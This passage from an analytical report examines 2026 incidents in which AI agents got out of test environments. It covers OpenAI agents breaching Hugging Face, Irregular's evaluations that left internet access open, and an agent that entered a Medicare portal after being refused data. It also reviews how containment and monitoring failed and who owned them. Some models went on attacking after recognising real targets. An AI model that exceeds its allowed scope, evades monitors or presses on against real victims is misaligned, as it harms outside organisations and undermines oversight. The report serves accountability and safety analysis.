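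The same hold works badly when the late organisation is a competitor. If C is late and A stops, some of A's customers will probably move to C, which gives C a reason to stay late. A and C could agree to stop together, but an agreement between competitors to delay their products raises competition law concerns. Anthropic's policy avoids a joint agreement by making some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what it knows about its competitors.

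OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026, mostly after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

| What the company stopped | What it waited for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run of that kind | Smaller runs, tests of its safeguards, more evidence of alignment | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August |
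| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, from September | Attempts by its own agents to break out, then repairs | Resumed after 11 days, on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Better control of unauthorised behaviour | Halted in September, no release reported |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | New rules for the testers | Ended on 31 August |
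| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | A classifier to monitor the model, and manual reviews | Mostly resumed by 31 August, some environments still paused then |
| Anthropic: early training of its next model | Changes to staffing and security | Delayed from November to January |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at practice tasks, matters here because the model may be using real tools during that practice.

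OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power of the work it covers. It does not say how much money the pauses cost. Scripps News reported that Amodei also wrote of "costly delays". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown how much ground it lost to rivals. Pauses can also harm customers. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* described how an earlier suspension of Anthropic's newest models had affected firms that use them, including security companies.

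OpenAI paused twice in the summer to wait for safeguards, but these did not prevent the next failure. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. This time it had teams of agents try to escape. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that the agents found unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and that it made repairs before resuming. An attempted escape is much better evidence than a list of new controls. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may remain.

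OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a separate pilot review by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

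In most of these pauses, the company was waiting on its own work. Anthropic's pause on outside tests comes closest to a release condition that another organisation had to meet. The incidents had happened in other firms' test environments, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set conditions for every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic had leverage over these testers because they need its models to do their work, but it has no such leverage over OpenAI.

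Anthropic is still delaying its next model. According to Scripps News, the company will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. A fixed wait is easy to verify, but it doesn't ensure that any checks are done, so the company should say what its staff must check in that time.

One of OpenAI's monitoring rules would suit a shared register. If its staff receive an alert about a critical security boundary and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A shared mitigation needs days rather than minutes, but the participants could adopt a similar default, under which an agreed activity stops after a missed date unless a named executive signs for it to continue.

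### From a missed date to an accepted risk

In this imaginary case, Developer C failed its security test in July 2027 and missed its 31 July deadline. The table covers 90 days of the case. A and B can't rely on the regulator's minimum standard because it has been delayed.

| Day | Date | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 July | Coordinator | Marks the action overdue, where all seven organisations can see it |
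| 3 | 3 August | Coordinator | Gives C a week to explain the delay and propose temporary protection |
| 10 | 10 August | C's Head of Security | Replies that replacing a backup service will take until January, and that he can't switch it off before then |
| 17 | 17 August | C's chief executive | Confirms the refusal in writing, because customers depend on the service |
| 24 | 24 August | Chief executives of A and B | Decide not to recall the engineers they lent to C |
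| 45 | 14 September | C's chief executive | Requires two people to approve every login to the backup service, and holds back C's next model |
| 87 | 26 October | Verifier | Reports that an outside team copied the dummy file again, on day 26 of its test instead of day 9 |
| 90 | 29 October | C's board | Accepts the remaining risk until 31 January 2028 |

The agreement allowed A and B to recall their engineers, but doing so would have delayed C further. C's chief executive decided on his own to hold back the model. The coordinator had not asked him to and did not need to know the launch date.

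The board acts on day 90 because the failed test showed that the original action is not complete, and somebody has to decide whether C may keep its weights online until it is. The Head of Security should not make that decision, since he would be excusing his own delay. The chief executive has already put customers' convenience first on one occasion, so the decision goes to the board.

The verifier estimates that the temporary protection has cut C's yearly chance of a theft from 30% to 15%. With A and B at 5% each, the chance of at least one theft falls from 36.8% to 23.3%. That is 60% of the planned reduction, but still well above the target of 14.3%. The board's entry could read:

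"Until 31 January 2028, C's board accepts an estimated 15% yearly chance that someone steals the weights. C will keep the two-person rule and will not release its next model until an outside team tries and fails to copy the dummy file. The board will meet within two days if anyone finds an unapproved login. This decision covers only the risk to C."

A and B each record separately that they know about the 23.3% and what they will do to prepare for a theft from C. The coordinator leaves the joint mitigation open and publishes the delay, but does not name the backup service. If C fails again in January, the acceptance lapses and A or B takes the case to the AI Office. The file will already contain the dates, the written refusal and the results of both tests.

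## The 2026 test breaches and who owned containment

Developer C is imaginary, but in 2026 several real AI companies relied on a shared mitigation that failed. Developers measure how well their models can hack by having them attack practice targets. They usually switch off some safeguards, because they can learn little about a model's ability if it refuses to attack. The models run as agents, using tools and taking many steps without a person directing each one. Outsiders are safe only while the agents cannot reach them, so someone has to keep the test environment closed. A developer that tests its own models can do this alone, but if it hires an evaluator to run the tests, containment depends on both.

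Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in any test. In some cases one company controlled the whole test, and in others two organisations shared the work, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what a named owner could have changed.

### Hugging Face: one company and several warnings

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a hacking test in July. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

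| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who set up the test? | OpenAI |
| Who ran the environment? | OpenAI |
| Who could stop it? | OpenAI, whose on-call staff advised on whether to |
| Who detected the breach? | Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff made the connection on 20 July |
| Who learned of it, and when? | Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's part on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
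| Who was harmed? | Hugging Face, which lost control of some production systems, limited internal data and four private code repositories. Agents also misused accounts at other services |

OpenAI had a warning around 26 May, when one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and instances of prohibited internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, but the incident response leaders did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

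Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice and act on several signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. Every warning reached someone on OpenAI's own staff, and those people all had a common superior, so OpenAI can't blame a gap between organisations.

The evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the attack but not the 27 June decision to let the test continue, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of who could have stopped it earlier.

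### One evaluator and four developers

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, tests models for several leading developers. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular operated the environments in the cases Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in July and August. These cases are separate from the Hugging Face breach. Google confirmed a fourth set of breaches in September. Irregular then said that all four companies' cases were the same issue and that it had told the developers involved in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

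The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that the models had been told they had no internet access, although the machines were connected. The table draws on Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a post of 4 August by OpenAI (2026), and press reports of what Meta, Google and Irregular confirmed. A dash marks information that does not seem to be in any public account.

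| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the test? | Irregular built the scenarios, Anthropic supplied a prompt | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| Who ran the environment? | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
| Who could stop it? | Anthropic, which halted all its cyber tests on 23 July | Irregular, which paused the tests | – | – |
| Who detected the breach? | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Irregular | – | – |
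| Who learned of it, and when? | Irregular and the victims, 27 July | OpenAI, 29 July; the victim, no date given | Meta, late July | Google, late July |
| When did the public learn? | 30 July | 4 August | Early August | 18 September |
| Who was harmed? | Three organisations | The owner of one website | One company | The owners of three systems |

In the most harmful case Anthropic reported, its model extracted a company's credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside machines. By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The numbers in the last row can't simply be added up, because models from several developers attacked the same website.

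Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the evaluator, and says neither company knew about it until Anthropic reviewed its records. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular agrees that it had made internet access available unintentionally. It adds that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, which may explain why the two companies had different expectations. None of the published accounts identifies the person who was supposed to check the connection.

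The accounts also differ on how much there was to fix. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario and does not regard the disclosures as materially separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer science professor, says in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". In a register, Irregular could close the action by disabling the scenario if only one was faulty, but three faulty scenarios would each need their own evidence.

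The count has also grown. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other customers had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's confirmation came six weeks later. After a search of about 481 million transcripts (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the*), Anthropic's count rose to four evaluations in which models had reached the internet, all built by the same partner.

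### Dividing containment into conditions

"Keep the agents contained" is too large for either company to own, for the same reason as "keep foreign states from stealing the weights". The next table uses Anthropic's three original incidents to divide it into smaller conditions. The middle column is an inference from what each company controlled.

| Condition | Who had authority | What happened |
|---|---|---|
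| No machine in the test can reach the internet | Irregular | Some could, from April at the latest |
| Names in the scenario belong to nobody real | Irregular | One matched a real website |
| The prompt describes the environment correctly and sets limits | Anthropic | It denied that there was internet access and did not limit where the model could look |
| Somebody watches the logs during the run | Both | Neither noticed for about three months |
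| The model stops if a target turns out to be real | Anthropic | One of three models did |

The first and last conditions back each other up. If the connection had been closed, the models' behaviour would have mattered much less. Even with it open, a model that stopped at the first real target would have limited the harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected as much but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The third model, an internal one, stopped once it realised the target was real, but it had already broken into a company's application. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that nobody designed as a comparison.

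Constantin argues that the breaches were a supplier management problem because they came from one faulty environment, and that they would have been a capability problem if four developers had each lost control of a model. The supplier's environment explains why the breaches happened together. It doesn't fully explain why a model that knew it was attacking a real company kept going, and Anthropic alone owned that problem.

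### The Medicare portal

In mid-June an OpenAI agent was researching Australian public spending on medicines. When a website refused it some data, the agent got into an old portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found this while reviewing the activity of models in training, not during a hacking test, but the same protection was missing. The table relies on Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), a press account that draws on official statements and parliamentary evidence and is less exact than a technical report.

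| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who set the task? | OpenAI |
| Who ran the environment? | OpenAI |
| Who could stop it? | OpenAI, but no public account identifies a post |
| Who detected the breach? | OpenAI, on 11 August |
| Who learned of it, and when? | The Australian government, on 10 September |
| Who was harmed? | Services Australia, from whose portal the agent copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The government believes that no personal data was involved |

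OpenAI sent its notice to a general email address for reporting security flaws, which staff reportedly check once a day. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman about a week earlier, but the government still had no formal notice of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*. The government may have been slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

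At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company now watches models in real time during tests and gets an alarm if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

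### How long each breach went unnoticed

The UK's AI Security Institute had a milder case in July, in an environment that it both ran and monitored. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. OpenAI reports that the Institute found 19 events outside the intended scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The Institute told The Record that it had found no harm.

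| Case | From breach to discovery | From discovery to telling the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Up to about 3 months | 3 days, for the two victims it reached |
| UK AI Security Institute | At most 3 days | – |
| Medicare | About 8 weeks | 30 days |
| New South Wales | – | Within 48 hours |

The Institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began. Staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August, so even an organisation that detects a problem quickly may take almost a week to inform the developer.

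Anthropic's and Irregular's first private warnings came faster. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Google's public confirmation came more than seven weeks after that. Irregular says it waited to post until its customers had made their statements, out of respect for their processes. Waiting protected the customers' confidentiality, but an evaluator that sees the same fault at four developers is also best placed to warn everyone else.

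### Would a named owner have made a difference?

The main evidence for naming an owner comes from the tests at Irregular. Either company could have checked before a run whether the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic says careful validation of this kind would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its word "misunderstanding" suggests that each company assumed the other had dealt with it, though neither has published enough to prove that.

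A joint register could have contained an entry like this:

"Irregular's head of infrastructure ensures that no machine in the test can reach the internet. Before each run, an Anthropic engineer tries to connect to five outside addresses from every machine, and every attempt fails. The result expires when anyone changes the environment."

Irregular owns the action because it controls the network. Anthropic can withhold its model if the check fails. A test meant to have internet access would need a different entry, requiring a list of permitted sites and someone to watch the traffic.

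Checking the connection is much easier than looking for its consequences afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading transcripts at random would have to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. Automated searches help, but Irregular notes that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. Irregular usually has to finish its tests within 48 to 72 hours, which is enough time to try five addresses but leaves little time to read logs.

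The objection to naming an owner is that the name itself contributes little to containment. Suppose Irregular's head of infrastructure had owned containment and had confirmed in good faith that the environment was closed. Anthropic would have had a signed confirmation, but the connection would still have been open. Anthropic might even have checked less because someone else was accountable. The entry above helps because it requires someone other than the owner to run a test, though a tester who didn't understand the network could still run the wrong one.

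The Hugging Face breach mostly fits this second account. OpenAI already controlled the whole environment, and its agents exploited a flaw that nobody there knew about, so an owner who confirmed that every setting matched the design could still have missed it. Better monitoring might have caught the agents in time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company was assessing its own system and already knew what to look for.

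Ownership inside OpenAI still mattered. One team saw signs in May, the on-call staff dealt with an alert in June, and other responders handled the outage in July. One person who received all three reports and had the power to keep the tests switched off might have connected them. OpenAI's plan supports both explanations, since the company promises better monitoring and clearer ownership of the response and of decisions to stop.

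OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done in the Medicare case until 11 August, so before then a named owner without monitoring wouldn't have known either. The company then took 30 days to tell the victim, and that delay looks much more like the result of having no owner. If one person at OpenAI had been responsible for notifying outsiders, and had a named contact in Canberra, it could plausibly have taken two or three days.

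The UK case is better evidence for monitoring than for either kind of naming. The Institute caught the activity quickly, but it had not told the agents how they could use the internet, even though it was plainly in charge.

Meta's and Google's cases probably belong in the same group as Anthropic's, because Irregular says they have the same cause. OpenAI's case at Irregular also fits in this group, but OpenAI's Hugging Face breach does not. Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement that Willison quoted on his blog, but this does not establish whether Meta had any duty to check.

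### What the organisations promised to fix

The table lists the main corrective actions that have been made public. Every owner is an organisation, because the published promises do not name individuals or job roles.

| Owner | Action | Date promised | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Settle who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart | – | Under way in August |
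| OpenAI | Build tools that can halt one type of test across the company | – | In development in August |
| OpenAI | Monitor models' reasoning and actions wherever they use tools | – | Expanding in August; real-time monitoring of tests by October |
| OpenAI | Review how it agrees scope, isolation and stop conditions with outside testers | "Coming weeks" from 4 August | – |
| OpenAI | Bring developers, evaluators and government institutes together on shared practices | "Coming weeks" from 4 August | – |
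| Anthropic | Check its evaluators more rigorously | – | New conditions for outside testers by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Expand continuous monitoring of test transcripts | – | – |
| Irregular | Remove the original fault | – | Done before 30 July, according to Irregular |
| Irregular | Document each test's setup and assumptions with the customer | – | – |
| Irregular | Recheck environments and fictional names before each run | – | – |
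| Irregular | Publish a white paper on safe testing | – | – |
| METR | Review Anthropic's incidents independently | – | Under way in October |
| Australian government | Set national AI standards that cover incident reporting | End of 2026 | Accepted the underlying recommendations in November |

Only the Australian government gave a firm date, and most of the promises have no criterion for deciding when they have been met. Woodward complained that Irregular's post lacked dates, named owners and criteria that outsiders could use to verify improvements. Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises also lack these, although both companies published far more detail about what had happened.

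Rechecking fictional names is useful, but it would not have caught an open connection. Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave several explanations for the matching name: human oversight, a website too obscure to find, and the possibility that someone registers a matching address after the test is written. Rechecking fully addresses only the last. The action to document the setup addresses the "misunderstanding" more directly, especially if the document also records who checked the connection and when.

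Anthropic says it is treating the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good attitude for a company whose models did the damage, and it should make Anthropic check its suppliers' work, but it doesn't settle which company does what. If Irregular does the same, both companies could write their own rules for the same network without deciding whose rule applies when they conflict.

### Inquiries, contracts and standards

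Australia's official inquiry has produced the clearest results so far. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to HeadTopics. It plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties, and it will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Companies will have to report breaches within a time limit the government has not yet announced, and those that do can expect some protection from penalties.

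These plans are for future incidents. The Australian Federal Police told Parliament it had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government does not expect OpenAI to face consequences, and HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no existing law. The proposed offence would make it harder for a developer to argue that no human was responsible for an intrusion. It's less clear how it would divide accountability between a developer and an evaluator like Irregular.

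The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. In October, METR was still reviewing Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That review could settle some of the questions about Irregular, because Anthropic said it was discussing access to all the transcripts with METR.

The contracts between Irregular and its customers do not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the contracts made anyone responsible for checking internet access. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts for such tests cover the specific job but not the infrastructure underneath it. A customer can agree on targets, exclusions and stop conditions and still run its model in a faulty environment. The commentary recommends letting customers ask, months later,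 whether their tests used a configuration that turned out to be wrong.

An evaluator could meet that request by keeping a short record of each run, with the configuration, the person who approved it, and the result of the connection test. With these records, Irregular could have listed every affected run and customer when it learned about the fault in July. The contract should also let either side stop a run at once, and specify who tells the victims and how soon. The victims are not parties to the contract, so they depend on someone else being required to tell them.

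No common standard for isolating these tests seems to have appeared by early December. Irregular has promised its white paper and OpenAI intends to contribute, but a paper by one supplier and its customers would not be binding on anyone. Developers could use a standard to compare suppliers only if government testing institutes and rival evaluators helped write it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside experts work inside their companies. Anthropic says these embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could presumably watch an engineer test the connection instead of reading about it afterwards. Its first choice is the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators objected in an open letter to embedded evaluators having other significant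 business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled. Until they are settled, an evaluator could see that a test environment is open without any agreement on whether they may stop the test or tell anyone outside the company.
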